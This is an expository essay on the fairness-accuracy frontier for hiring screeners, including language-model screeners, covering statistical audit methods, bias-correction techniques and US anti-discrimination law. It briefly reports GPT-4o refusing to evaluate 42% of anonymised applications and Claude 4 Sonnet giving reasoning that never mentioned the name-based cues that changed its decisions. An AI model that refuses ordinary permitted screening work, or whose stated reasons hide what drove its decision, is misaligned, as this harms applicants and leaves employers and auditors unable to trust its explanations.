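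Hiding group identity makes every such designer worse off when the inputs are strictly balanced, meaning that each group has a strictly lower error than the other under the rule that is best for that group. The reason is clear in an extreme example where half of each group's applicants have a licence and the other half have long experience instead. In group A, 80% of the licensed applicants and 20% of the experienced ones can do the job. In group B, the percentages are reversed.

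| Rule | Error in A | Error in B |
|---|---|---|
| Interview everyone with a licence | 20% | 80% |
| Interview everyone with experience | 80% | 20% |
| Choose between the two rules by coin toss | 50% | 50% |
| Use the licence for A and experience for B | 20% | 20% |

Only the last rule requires knowing the group, and it is at least as good as the others in every respect. Someone who cares only about accuracy would choose it, and so would someone who puts equality first and uses accuracy only to break ties.

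With skewed inputs, hiding applicants' group doesn't hurt an employer that uses the imperfect screener and cares only about accuracy, because it would treat high scorers alike anyway. An employer that wants equality does much worse. With 78 interviews and no knowledge of the group, the only way it can give qualified people in A and B the same chance is to ignore the scores and choose at random. That reaches about 31 qualified people, compared with 59 when the employer knows the group. An employer that doesn't know the group therefore gives up five times as many qualified people for each percentage point it takes off the gap.

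Whether removing another input helps also depends on whether the designer can use group identity. Liang and colleagues consider a test that is always right about members of one group and right 60% of the time about members of the other. Half of each group is qualified, and nothing else is known about them. The test lowers the error rate from 50% in both groups to 0% in the first and 40% in the second. A designer who cares only about equal error rates would ban the test, although it helps both groups. If the designer can use group identity, a better option is to add noise to the first group's results until both error rates are 40%.

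At the retailer that Benson and colleagues studied, ratings of "potential" were informative but underestimated women. Adjusting such a rating by group looks best on the curve, but the law limits these adjustments, so that option may not be available. Deleting the rating is easier to defend when the employer may not adjust it.

### What the theory takes for granted

Liang and colleagues assume that the designer knows how the inputs, qualification and group membership are related, and that this relationship stays the same when the rule is in use. In hiring, the relationship can change whenever the pool of applicants changes. Assuming that the designer knows the relationship is a bigger problem, because the employer usually learns who was qualified only among the people it hired.

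The main model also measures both accuracy and fairness by the same kind of error. This suits medicine, where doctors and patients both want a correct diagnosis, but an unqualified applicant who gets the job may not regard that as a mistake. Liang and colleagues give hiring as an example where people might judge accuracy by whether suitable candidates get the job and fairness by the difference in hiring rates between groups. Their main theorem extends to separate measures if one redefines balance accordingly.

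When the number of places is fixed, the theorem about the frontier's shape still holds, but equalising errors can now change the disadvantaged group's error, because a place taken from one group can go to the other. Extending the theory to more than two groups first requires defining fairness among them, and Liang and colleagues only suggest a definition.

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the theory treats a perfect predictor as perfectly fair, even if fewer people in one group are qualified because of past discrimination.

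### The form of the best rules

Knowing the shape of the frontier doesn't tell an employer how to get there. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, describe the rules that do. They let p stand for the chance that an applicant is qualified, given everything in the application. For a wide range of fairness measures, every rule on the frontier applies a cutoff to p within each group, and the cutoff can differ between groups. When the measure is equal selection rates or equal opportunity, the rule selects the people above the cutoff:

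interview an applicant from group g if p ≥ t_g

Under some other measures, the best rule for a group may instead select the people below the cutoff (p < t_g).

The proof works by swapping applicants. If a rule interviews a woman with p = 0.6 and rejects another woman with p = 0.8, swapping them leaves the women's selection rate unchanged and adds 0.2 qualified interviewees on average, so the original rule was not on the frontier for equal selection rates. Only a cutoff allows no such swap. For other standards, the swap has to involve unequal numbers of people, but the argument is the same.

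The imperfect screener fits this description. When the employer equalises opportunity, the cutoff is 0.9 in A and 0.125 in B. With only two score levels, many applicants score exactly at the cutoff, so the employer has to choose among them by lottery.

A rule that selects the people below the cutoff prefers the worse candidates. It can be on the frontier when the fairness measure counts how much people benefit from a decision and when selection harms those who turn out to be unqualified. In Wilms and Heitz's example, a qualified person gains 1 from being selected and an unqualified person loses 1. The decision-maker gains 1 from selecting a qualified person and loses 0.5 from selecting an unqualified one.

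Suppose the group with better prospects benefits more on average, and the decision-maker wants to narrow the difference by reducing that group's benefit. Rejecting someone who is certain to succeed reduces the group's benefit by 1, and the decision-maker loses 1. Rejecting someone with p = 0.6 reduces the benefit by only 0.2, and the decision-maker loses 0.4, twice as much per unit of benefit removed. The decision-maker therefore loses least by rejecting the group's best candidates. In the paper's simulated population, rules of this kind made up most of the frontier.

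I would not take this as a recommendation, and neither do Wilms and Heitz, who point to the moral debate about such rules. But a screener can be on the frontier and still be unacceptable, so an employer should check whom the rule selects within each group as well as the two summary numbers. The best rules under equal selection rates or equal opportunity avoid this problem because they always prefer the applicant with the higher p within a group.

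The theorem covers one fairness measure at a time. It also allows rules that use group identity, though a system may approximate separate cutoffs for each group without that information, as happened in one of the paper's experiments.

### Why a screener may lie off the frontier

In that experiment, Wilms and Heitz used census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. They compared their own cutoffs with an existing method that trains a model to balance accuracy against equal selection rates. The trained model was off the frontier, with lower accuracy at the same level of fairness.

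The trained model did worse even at the point of highest accuracy, where the best cutoff is the same for both groups and knowing a person's group gives no advantage. Its lack of access to group identity therefore doesn't fully explain the shortfall. Its cutoff was blurred, meaning it accepted some people just below the line and rejected some just above it. When the researchers asked for smaller gaps, the model produced different blurred cutoffs for the two groups, presumably by using other features that correlate with group membership.

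A language model's ratings of the same applicant can vary from run to run, so whether an applicant near the cutoff passes can depend on chance. Averaging several ratings should improve accuracy without necessarily widening the gap between groups.

A preference for one group can also push a screener off the frontier. Suppose a bias against B's names leads the imperfect screener to replace four high scorers from B with four low scorers from A. It then reaches 91% of the qualified people in A and 60% of those in B, for a total of about 63. Removing the bias raises the total to 66 and cuts the gap from 31 points to 20, so the correction improves both accuracy and fairness.

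Comparing several products can show that one of them is off the frontier. *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) compares embedding models that search for candidates. One family, E5, was less effective and less fair than the alternatives in nearly all configurations. An employer using E5 could probably improve both effectiveness and fairness by switching.

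The best of the tested products may not be on the true frontier, because a screener that nobody tested could beat them all. The frontier also depends on the information available. For example, the imperfect screener is no longer on the frontier once a work test is added.

### A different standard gives a different curve

The first example used equal opportunity as the measure of fairness. Other standards require different selections from the same pool and number of interviews (78). The table shows the best selection that meets each standard exactly, for an employer that knows each applicant's group. Interview counts are rounded.

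| Standard | Interviews in A, high and low scorers | Interviews in B, high and low scorers | Qualified people reached, A and B | Total qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 and 0 | 28 and 0 | 90% and 70% | 66.0 |
| Equal opportunity | 41 and 0 | 28 and 9 | 74% and 74% | 59.0 |
| Equal selection rates | 39 and 0 | 28 and 11 | 70% and 75% | 57.5 |
| Same share of interviewees qualified | 41 and 9 | 28 and 0 | 75% and 70% | 58.5 |
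| Equal rates among the qualified and among the unqualified | 40 and 5 | 28 and 5 | 72% and 72% | 57.8 |

The totals are close, but the standards help different people. Under equal selection rates, qualified applicants in B have a better chance of being selected than those in A. The fourth row applies the idea of equal meaning to interviews, so interviewees from both groups are equally likely to be qualified. The best way to do this is to replace nine of A's high scorers with nine of its low scorers, which makes A's interviewees less likely to be qualified without benefiting B.

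Making a screener fairer by one standard can make it less fair by another. Before the employer equalises opportunity, 90% of the interviewees from A and 75% of those from B are qualified. Afterwards, these shares are 90% and 60%, so the difference has doubled. The share of unqualified people who are let through also changes, from 10% in both groups to 8% in A and 21% in B. An employer that announces it has made its screening fairer therefore needs to say which standard of fairness it means.

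The choice of measure also affected which models were on the frontier in the hiring-search benchmark. On short queries, the older model Arctic Embed (l) was the most effective, and it also had the most stable results in French and German. Its successor stayed on the frontier when the researchers measured whether results leaned towards one group.

*A Theoretical Approach to Characterize the Accuracy-Fairness Trade-off Pareto Frontier* (Tang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) shows that under equalised odds, the standard in the last row, accuracy may fall gradually at first and then drop sharply as the rule approaches full equality. This can happen when the other features only partly reveal group membership. When they reveal it fully, the frontier is mostly continuous.

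Choosing at random between the rules on either side of the drop would achieve the outcomes in between, but an employer might not want to tell applicants that a lottery decided which rule applied to them. Without a lottery, gaining the last few points of equality could reduce accuracy far more than gaining all the earlier ones. An employer should therefore estimate the whole curve before it commits to a target, rather than extrapolate from the first few points of equality.

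## Aiming an audit at a chosen point

An employer that has estimated its whole trade-off curve can choose a point on it as a target. An auditor can then check whether the screener is at that point, instead of checking whether there is any gap between groups. The employer might have chosen a seven-point gap because closing it would have meant missing too many qualified people, while a screener with no gap might be picking applicants at random.

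### Waste and choice

In the pool of 200 applicants, bias against B's names led one screener to replace four high scorers from B with four low scorers from A. Suppose the employer is aiming for the frontier point where the gap between qualified people in A and B is 6.7 percentage points.

| | Gap, in points | Qualified people interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| The biased screener | 30.8 | 63.4 |
| Frontier point with the same accuracy | 12.6 | 63.4 |
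| The employer's target | 6.7 | 61.4 |

The distance from the first row to the second is waste. The employer could cut the gap by 18 points and still interview as many qualified people, so nobody who cares about fairness or accuracy has a reason to stay put. Going from the second row to the third cuts the gap by another six points and costs two qualified interviewees. Whether that is a good trade depends on the employer's values. (Both frontier points require the employer to treat the groups' scores differently, which the law may not allow.)

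Simply removing the bias would produce a different improvement, reaching 66 qualified people with a gap of 20 points. So an auditor can prove that a screener is wasteful but can't say which improvement the employer should make.

### Testing whether a better screener exists

The statistical tests for waste were designed with disparate-impact cases in mind, where a complainant can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative. Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, start from the assumption that no rule improves on the current one, and see whether the data contradict it:

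1. Split the records at random into two halves.
2. Use one half to find a promising alternative, by any search method.
3. On the other half, test whether the alternative is more accurate for group A, more accurate for group B, and has a smaller gap. All three improvements have to be statistically significant, so the p-value for the split is the largest of the three.
4. Repeat with new random splits and take the median p-value. Conclude that an improvement exists only if the median is below 0.025, half the usual threshold.

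Splitting the data matters because a rule that closely fits one set of records may do badly on new ones. Taking the median protects against an analyst who keeps re-splitting the data until the desired answer appears. With ten independent attempts at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Auerbach and colleagues prove that, if the p-values are independent, the median of seven splits is already harder to manipulate than a single split.

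Auerbach and colleagues applied the test to a commercial algorithm that a hospital used to enrol patients in a care programme. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score and enrolled the top 3%. They counted the chronic illnesses that enrolled patients had in the following year. They called an algorithm more accurate if the Black and White patients it enrolled each had more of these illnesses on average, and fairer if the two averages were closer together.

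| First of seven splits | Hospital's algorithm | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Illnesses per enrolled Black patient | 6.33 | 7.44 |
| Illnesses per enrolled White patient | 5.14 | 7.35 |
| Difference | 1.19 | 0.09 |

Under the hospital's algorithm, the enrolled Black patients were sicker, which suggests that Black patients had to be sicker to get a place. The alternative enrolled patients with greater needs from both groups and nearly removed the difference. The median p-value was 0.0001. Auerbach and colleagues tested for improvements of different sizes and found that the hospital could cut the disparity by up to 64% without losing accuracy for either group.

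The result depends on the hospital's goal. Its algorithm predicted costs, and when Auerbach and colleagues measured accuracy by the expected costs of enrolled patients, they could not establish that a better alternative existed. Similarly, an employer's screener that is hard to improve on at agreeing with past recruiters might be easy to improve on at finding people who do the job well.

A test that finds no improvement doesn't prove that the screener is on the frontier, because the search may have been too weak or the records too few. The test can also allow for some loss, which makes it useful for checking whether a target is realistic. For example, an auditor could test whether any rule would halve the gap while lowering each group's accuracy by at most 5%.

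### Estimating the frontier itself

Liu and Molinari (2024), in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, test for a less discriminatory alternative without having to find one. They use the group errors e_A and e_B from the theory of Liang and colleagues. For any weights w_A and w_B on the two errors, they estimate how far the current screener falls short of the best possible rule:

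shortfall = (w_A e_A + w_B e_B) − lowest weighted error that any rule could achieve

If the shortfall is zero for some choice of weights, the screener is the best available for somebody with those priorities, and it is on the frontier. If every choice leaves a shortfall, a less discriminatory alternative exists. The test therefore finds the weights that make the shortfall smallest and checks whether it is still too large to be chance. (The weight on the better-off group's error can be negative, because someone who cares enough about equality would accept more errors there.)

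The biased screener makes the wrong decision about 13.2% of A applicants and 18% of B applicants. With the two groups weighted equally, its average error is 15.6%. Interviewing all the high scorers and nobody else gives 13%, so the screener's shortfall is 2.6 points. If the employer can use group membership, no other weights bring the shortfall to zero.

Liu and Molinari also estimate the distance from the current screener to the fairest point on the frontier. But their method considers all possible rules, regardless of how many people would be interviewed under each. Auerbach and colleagues point out that this method can't account for a limit on places, whereas their own test can. Most employers have a fixed number of interviews, so the Auerbach test usually suits hiring better.

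Both tests require knowing which applicants were qualified, but hiring records show this only for people the employer hired. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, assume that the current screener was right about everyone whose outcome is unknown, which is the assumption most favourable to it. If another rule still does better, it would do better whatever the missing outcomes really were.

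Suppose a screener rejects all 100 applicants of a certain type, but recruiters overrule it and hire 60 of them, of whom 54 do well. Even if the other 40 would all have failed, which is the assumption most favourable to the screener, rejecting everyone is wrong 54 times and accepting everyone is wrong 46 times. If the recruiters had hired only 30, of whom 27 did well, rejecting everyone could be wrong as few as 27 times and accepting everyone as many as 73 times, so we couldn't tell from the records which was more accurate.

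The full method applies this reasoning to all types of applicant at once and measures fairness by equal selection rates. When it detects waste, it also produces a single rule that is more accurate for both groups, without a larger gap in selection rates, whatever the missing outcomes are. But the records must include successes and failures among every type of applicant. If nobody overrules the screener's rejections, the employer would have to hire or test some of the rejected applicants to get such records.

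Liu and colleagues offer a second method that works with other measures of fairness and accuracy. It gives more weight to applicants with known outcomes if employers rarely select applicants of their type. If outcomes are known for one in four applicants of some type, each of those counts four times. This assumes that selected applicants are no better than rejected ones who look similar in the data, which is doubtful when recruiters have interviewed them. The paper is still a draft, and work on the software and applications continues.

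### Estimating the frontier with little data or access

A rejected applicant who sues usually can't train an alternative model, and the employer may refuse to share its own. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, propose estimating the frontier with small models and extrapolating to large ones. They measure accuracy by cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily, and fairness by the gap in selection rates. Their main result is an upper limit on the loss of the best model at each gap Δ. Leaving out a small error term, it has the form

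lowest loss at gap Δ ≤ B(N, D) + g(Δ)

where N is the size of the model and D the amount of training data. The shape of the curve, g, depends on the population and not on the model. A larger model or more data therefore moves the whole curve down without changing its shape. Earlier research on scaling suggests that B falls roughly in line with 1/N^α + 1/D^β, where α and β are positive constants.

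The claimant trains as few as seven small models on a sample of the employer's data, each with a different penalty for unequal selection rates. The best combinations of loss and selection-rate gap form the small models' curve. The claimant then works out how far the curve should drop for a model as large as the employer's, and checks whether the employer's model lies above the lowered curve.

Suppose the small models reach a loss of 0.50 at a gap of 15 points and 0.52 at a gap of 5 points, and the curve is expected to drop by 0.06 for a large model. A large model could then reach a loss of 0.46 at a gap of 5 points. If the employer's model has a loss of 0.47 and a gap of 15 points, a less discriminatory alternative should exist. The real frontier may be better still, because the formula gives an upper limit.

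Besides the sample of training data, the claimant needs test data and estimates of N and D. This is much less to ask for than access to the model, though developers of commercial language models often keep N and D secret too. The theory also assumes that group membership shifts everyone's log-odds of a good outcome by the same amount, and that the best models fit both groups in a similar way. Cen and colleagues found that the formula still worked in simulations that broke their assumptions, but the simulations used synthetic data.

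If the method were extended to a general-purpose language model, it would be unclear what D should count, because such a model did not learn from a set of labelled job applications. The method would be easier to defend for a model that a vendor trained specifically to predict hiring outcomes.

### How far a search can go

A claimant with enough data can almost always find a rule that looks better than the employer's. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) give the extreme example of a rule that selects exactly the successful people in the employer's old data and everyone in its new data. This useless rule has perfect accuracy on the old data and no gap between groups on the new data. They therefore argue that a court should ask how an alternative can reasonably be expected to perform on future applicants. A much more complicated model deserves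 more suspicion, because it can fit past data without learning anything general.

An employer might reply that equal selection rates are impossible at its level of accuracy. Laufer and colleagues work out when this is true. They define a rule's usefulness U as the share of qualified people it selects minus λ times the share of unqualified people it selects, where λ reflects how costly the second kind of error is. If A has the larger share of qualified people, a rule with equal selection rates can match the current one whenever the current one's U is at most

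U* = 1 − min(n_A/n₊, λn_B/n₋) × (q_A − q_B)

Here n_A and n_B are the sizes of the groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of qualified and unqualified people, and q_A and q_B are the shares of each group that are qualified. For the pool of 200 with λ = 1, U* is 1 − (100/120) × 0.2, or 0.83. The unbiased screener, which interviews all the high scorers, has a U of 66/80 − 12/120, or 0.725, so a rule with equal selection rates could match it. For example, the employer could interview all 80 qualified people and 20 unqualified people from B.

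But the employer doesn't know who the qualified people are. With 78 interviews and the scores it has, equal selection rates reduce the number of qualified interviewees from 66 to 57.5. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonable model can't reach every point their theorem allows. The theorem refutes the claim that equality is mathematically impossible, but a claimant still has to show that a usable rule gets close.

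Finding the best alternative is also computationally hard in general, though Laufer and colleagues prove that an employer with full information can efficiently find one as close to the best as it likes. In practice, simple searches sometimes help. Laufer and colleagues trained models on census records to predict who earned over $50,000, made many versions by resampling the training data, and chose the one with the smallest gap out of 100. For random forests, which combine many decision trees, this cut the gap on new data by about one percentage point and slightly increased U. For logistic regression, it cut the gap by 1.7 points but lowered U. On a much smaller set of German credit records, where the gap was already tiny, no search clearly reduced it.

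The chosen version often wasn't the fairest on the final test data. Among the random forests made by resampling, it had the smallest gap 37% of the time. On the credit data, it did so about 1% of the time, no better than picking one of the 100 at random. Laufer and colleagues conclude that courts should be careful about punishing an employer for rejecting a version that later turned out to be fairer.

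### A procedure for a language model

An employer can combine these ideas into a routine for its own screener:

1. **Fix the standard, the target and the tolerance** before seeing any results. For example, the gap among qualified people should be 7 percentage points, give or take 5, and at least 75% of qualified people should get an interview.
2. **Gather representative applications with known qualifications.** The best source is a work test given to randomly chosen applicants. Résumés built in a known order are cheaper, but cover only simple comparisons.
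3. **Estimate the operating point and its uncertainty**, using the employer's real instructions, cutoff and model version.
4. **Adjust the screener**, removing waste first, since that requires no sacrifice.
5. **Retest on applications that played no part in the adjustment.**
6. **Repeat after every update** to the model or the instructions.

The third step uses an equivalence test centred on the target instead of on zero. The gap is on target if the whole range around its estimate lies between 2 and 12 points, and off target if the whole range lies outside those limits. If the range crosses a limit, the auditor needs more data. The screener must also pass a separate test of the accuracy requirement.

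A narrow tolerance requires a large sample. Suppose the screener selects 79% of qualified people in A and 72% in B, so the gap is exactly the 7-point target. With 500 qualified people from each group, the range extends about 4.5 points either side of the estimated gap, so the auditor could confirm the target only if the estimate fell within about half a point of 7. The auditor needs about 1,250 qualified people from each group to have an 80% chance of confirming it. A small employer could choose a wider tolerance or share the work with others that use the same screener for similar jobs.

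The fifth step needs new data because trying many adjustments makes the best one look better than it is. Suppose an employer tries 20 wordings of its instructions, each on a separate sample of 500 qualified people per group, and the true gap is 7 points with every wording. On average, the smallest of the 20 estimated gaps will be about 2 points. An employer that relied on that estimate would believe it had nearly closed the gap when the gap was still 7 points.

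If the old version is still available after an update, the employer can run both versions on the same applications. This shows which decisions changed and requires fewer applications than estimating each version's gap separately.

### What each adjustment can do

**Instructions** are the easiest thing to change. Telling a model to ignore race and sex works well in simple tests, but *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that it often fails under more realistic conditions. Karvonen and Marks gave models real résumés with different names and one of four instructions against bias. The gaps by race and sex were close to zero until they added details such as the company's name, location and culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

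When the prompt included a description of Meta's culture and asked for a yes-or-no answer, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points. The gap for Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model rose from 2 to 11 points. These gaps are much larger than most in other name-swap experiments, and they consistently favoured Black candidates and women. Removing the diversity language from the description made little difference. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but it came back when they also had to be highly selective.

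Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed, and none of its reasoning mentioned race or sex. An employer therefore can't use the model's stated reasons to check whether an instruction works.

Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested whether telling models to disregard name and gender reduces bias. They converted 60 American résumés into the standard Japanese format, gave them 12 pairs of male and female names, and had five models score them from 1 to 10. Résumés with women's names scored 0.162 points higher on average. The instruction reduced this gap by only 0.023 points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 0.068 to an increase of 0.021. It may have had no effect, and is unlikely to have removed much more than two fifths of the gap. The study tested only one wording, and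 another might work better.

**Removing names** reduced the effect of a female name by 0.135 points out of 0.139 in the same study. But the men's and women's files differed only in their names, so removing them had to eliminate the effect, apart from noise. The result can't be extended to real applicants, whose files contain other cues, as Gaebler and colleagues showed with the Texas applications. Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured anonymised candidates who belonged to an alumni network of a historically Black college over those from a mostly White one.

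When Hoffstedde and colleagues anonymised applications by replacing each name with a marker for a private person, GPT-4o refused to evaluate 42% of them. An employer that treated a refusal as a rejection would have turned those applicants away because it had removed their names.

**Editing the model's internal representations** worked best at removing the effect of race and sex. As a model reads a text, each layer represents it as long lists of numbers, called activations. Karvonen and Marks compared the average activations for texts about Black and White people, and likewise for men and women, to find the direction in which they differ. While the model reads an application, the edit moves every activation v to the midpoint between the groups along that direction:

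v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where u is the direction, with length 1, and b is the midpoint. The rest of the activation stays the same. They found the directions using a separate set of artificial texts, yet the edit kept the gaps below 2.5 points in all their realistic tests, and usually below 1 point. It also worked when the only cue was a college.

The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 0.1 percentage points for the Mistral model, 0.5 for Gemma 2, 1.1 for the larger Gemma 3 model and 3.7 for the smaller one. Average acceptance rates in unbiased settings changed by at most 1.8%. MMLU doesn't measure whether a screener picks the right candidates, so these results show how the edit affects the gap but not where it puts the screener on the curve. Making the edit also requires access to the model's internals, which the companies behind most commercial models don't provide.

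These three methods try to stop the model from reacting to race or sex. They can remove the waste caused by those reactions, but they can't move a screener to whichever point the employer chooses. For example, hiding the names would leave the unbiased screener's 20-point gap unchanged, because that gap comes from less accurate scores for B.

The employer can move the screener along the frontier by changing its **cutoffs**, which is how the best rules described by Wilms and Heitz work. It can calculate the effect of a new cutoff from scores it already has, without running the model again. It needs to know how well the scores predict qualification in each group, and it may need a different cutoff for each group, which raises legal problems. A single cutoff is easier to defend but gives less control over the gap.

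A five-point rating also limits how closely the employer can match its chosen point on the trade-off. Lowering the cutoff from 4 to 3 might let in another third of the applicants. Averaging several ratings of each application, or asking for a score out of 100, gives the employer more cutoffs to choose from, but it then has to check that the finer scores help identify who is qualified.

### Which steps researchers have demonstrated

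Researchers have shown that most of these steps work, but on different systems. Castleman and colleagues measured how often language models choose the better candidate and which groups benefit from their mistakes, which together describe an operating point. Karvonen and Marks changed the gap in language models but did not measure how well the models picked qualified people. Auerbach and colleagues tested for waste in a hospital's algorithm, and Wilms and Heitz compared cutoffs on census records.

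A fairly small experiment could combine two of these steps. Researchers could take an open model, run Castleman and colleagues' pairs of résumés through it in a realistic hiring context, and repeat the test after editing its representations of race and sex. If the edited model chose the better candidate at least as often and its mistakes favoured neither group, the edit would have reduced bias without reducing accuracy. If it chose the better candidate less often, the employer would have to decide whether a smaller gap between the groups was worth the lost accuracy.

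## What the law asks of an audit and what it lets an employer adjust

An employer that knows how well its scores predict qualification in each group can usually narrow a gap between groups with the least loss of accuracy by giving each group its own cutoff. In the United States, federal law forbids this when race or sex defines the groups. The employer can still narrow the gap in other ways, but they either reduce accuracy more or require better information about applicants.

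### Limits on means and limits on results

Under Title VII, the theory of disparate treatment bars an employer from letting a protected trait affect a decision, while disparate impact limits how unequal the results may be between groups without a job-related reason.

A disparate-treatment claim does not require measuring who was qualified. The complainant can win by showing that race or sex was "a motivating factor" in the decision, so a name-swap experiment is relevant evidence. In *Ames v. Ohio* (2025), the Supreme Court held that workers from a majority group face the same standard of proof as anyone else, so a model that slightly favors women or Black applicants, as many recent ones do, is also a legal risk. Courts have not settled whether a model's response to a name counts as the employer's motive, but an employer that keeps using the model after an audit reveals the preference would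 have a weak defense.

A disparate impact analysis first compares selection rates, and considers qualifications only when the employer defends its practice. The Uniform Guidelines, the 1978 federal rules on employee selection, also regulate how employers use scores. Cutoffs should normally match what the workforce would regard as acceptable proficiency. If ranking applicants produces a larger gap in selection rates than a pass mark would, the employer needs enough evidence of "validity and utility" to justify ranking (Code of Federal Regulations, 2000). So an employer that interviews the 78 applicants with the highest model scores may need stronger evidence than one that interviews everybody who passes. An employer using a general-purpose model that nobody has checked against job performance may have no such evidence.

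### The ban on separate cutoffs

Under Title VII, an employer making hiring or promotion decisions may not change anyone's result on an employment-related test because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, or set "different cutoff scores" for groups defined by those traits (U.S. Code, 2011).

Congress added the ban in 1991 to end within-group norming. Public employment offices had used an aptitude test to refer people to jobs, and converted each score to a percentile within the applicant's own racial group, so applicants of different races could get the same percentile with different scores. Opponents challenged this in 1986 as racial discrimination, according to Portland State University's *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification*. A National Academies committee nevertheless recommended in 1989, two years before the ban, that some form of score adjustment continue,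 partly because the test predicted job performance only modestly and its mistakes fell more heavily on minority applicants who could have done the work. In today's terms, the committee had found a violation of equal opportunity and proposed to correct it by using group identity.

The cost of that choice is easy to calculate for the pool of 200 applicants. The imperfect screener interviews 66 qualified people and has a 20-point gap between qualified people in groups A and B. Suppose the employer wants to halve the gap without adding to its 78 interviews:

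| How the employer halves the gap | Qualified people interviewed | Needs to know each applicant's group? |
|---|---|---|
| A separate cutoff for each group | 62.5 | Yes |
| A partial lottery with the same odds for everyone with the same score | 48.6 | No |
| A work test that makes the scores more accurate for B | 69 | No |

In the lottery, high scorers have a 69.5% chance of an interview and low scorers have a 19.5% chance. The lottery loses 17.4 qualified interviewees, five times as many as separate cutoffs, which the law forbids. The work test does better than either, but it costs money, and the employer can't know beforehand whether it will improve the scores for B.

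The ban covers aptitude tests, but it is less clear whether a language model's rating of a résumé or a manager's rating of an employee's potential counts as a "test". An employer gains little by arguing that such ratings don't count, because setting a lower cutoff for women would still be treating people differently by sex.

Under the narrower reading in the Portland State notes, the ban prohibits adjustments made solely to remove adverse impact, but an employer may take group membership into account if this makes predictions more accurate without increasing adverse impact. This reading would help the retailer whose ratings of potential underestimated women, since raising some of those ratings should improve its predictions. But the ban has no exception for accuracy and covers promotion as well as hiring, so an employer who relied on this reading would be taking a considerable risk.

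Legal scholars also disagree about using group data to build a screener that then treats every applicant alike. Fagan (2025) describes the split in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*. Pauline Kim argues that some ways of removing bias from an algorithm aren't discrimination and need no special justification. Jason Bent thinks race-aware methods need the same justification as affirmative action, and Sandra Mayson notes that using race in a model may amount to intentional discrimination.

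Karvonen and Marks's edit of a model's activations falls within this dispute. Finding the edit required data about race, but the employer applies it to every application in the same way, and all applicants face the same cutoff. The edit seems much easier to defend than separate cutoffs, though a court could still ask why the employer made it.

### Changing a screener because of its results

The most important case about motive is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, used an exam to decide which firefighters to consider for promotion. White firefighters did better than the others, and the city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results was disparate treatment, because the city had no "strong basis in evidence" for thinking it would lose such a claim.

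The Court also said that before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. An employer can therefore compare models and instructions on old or invented applications, choose one, and then apply it to everybody. If it instead replaces the model after seeing that this year's shortlist has too few women, its position is much closer to New Haven's.

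The Office of Legal Counsel takes a stricter view in its June 2026 opinion for the EEOC. It argues that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination against the group it disadvantages if the purpose was to alter the racial balance. On this view, the work test could be unlawful if the employer adopted it to narrow the gap rather than to find better workers. The employer in the example has a good defense because the test finds three more qualified people. It would have no such defense for the lottery, which makes sense only as a way to narrow the gap.

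### Which alternatives an employer has to adopt

A complainant can defeat an employer's defence by identifying a less discriminatory alternative. The statute calls this an "alternative employment practice" and leaves the meaning to earlier case law, so its text does not specify how much accuracy the employer has to give up. The Office of Legal Counsel holds that the alternative must be "equally effective", but it adds those words in square brackets when it quotes the statute.

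If the alternative has to be equally effective, the law requires an employer to reduce the gap only when doing so doesn't reduce accuracy. For example, one screener's bias against B's names left it with 63.4 qualified interviewees and a gap of 31 points. Removing the bias gives 66 and a gap of 20. A complainant could point to that alternative because it is better on both measures and treats everyone alike. The complainant couldn't use the frontier point with 63.4 qualified interviewees and a 12.6-point gap, because the employer could reach it only with separate cutoffs. Courts that accept an alternative that is *about* as effective could require an employer to give up a little accuracy, but how much is unclear.

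Fagan makes a similar proposal for proxies. If two algorithms are equally accurate and only one uses postal codes, the employer should use the other. Where dropping a proxy slightly reduces accuracy, Fagan suggests that lawmakers could cap how much predictive power may come from proxies. Complainants would remain responsible for finding the alternative algorithm, since an employer has little incentive to search hard for evidence against itself. To do this, they need data for testing, which rejected applicants rarely have.

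This part of the law involves comparing how well two screeners work, but the comparison measures qualifications only if the data show who could do the job.

### The federal retreat

The EEOC adopted a new National Enforcement Plan on June 4, 2026. Its announcement (EEOC, 2026) puts intentional discrimination first and does not mention disparate impact. In the plan itself, the agency acknowledges that Congress wrote the disparate-impact doctrine into Title VII but commits not to begin, develop or continue litigation based on it, according to Cooley's *EEOC Issues New National Enforcement Plan* (2026).

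The memo that the press reported five days later is the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion, which concludes that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional. It would change each step of a disparate-impact claim:

- **Cause.** The complainant would have to show, from the first pleading onwards, that the particular practice caused the gap, and not outside factors or the employer's other practices.
- **Justification.** The employer would have to show only that the practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. Background checks and aptitude tests would count as job-related unless they were irrational or arbitrary. An older EEOC document says instead that the employer must prove job-relatedness and business necessity.
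- **Alternatives.** The complainant would need specific evidence of an available alternative that works equally well and has less impact.

The Office's main argument is that almost every qualification affects some group more than another, so liability for gaps pushes employers towards quotas. This worry has some basis because even the perfect screener in the pool of 200 fails the four-fifths rule, and an employer worried about liability might respond by equalising selection rates. But the Guidelines already address this by letting the employer prove that its method is valid. The opinion weakens that step. If a plausible reason were enough, an employer could defend an untested model without checking whether its scores predict anything about the job.

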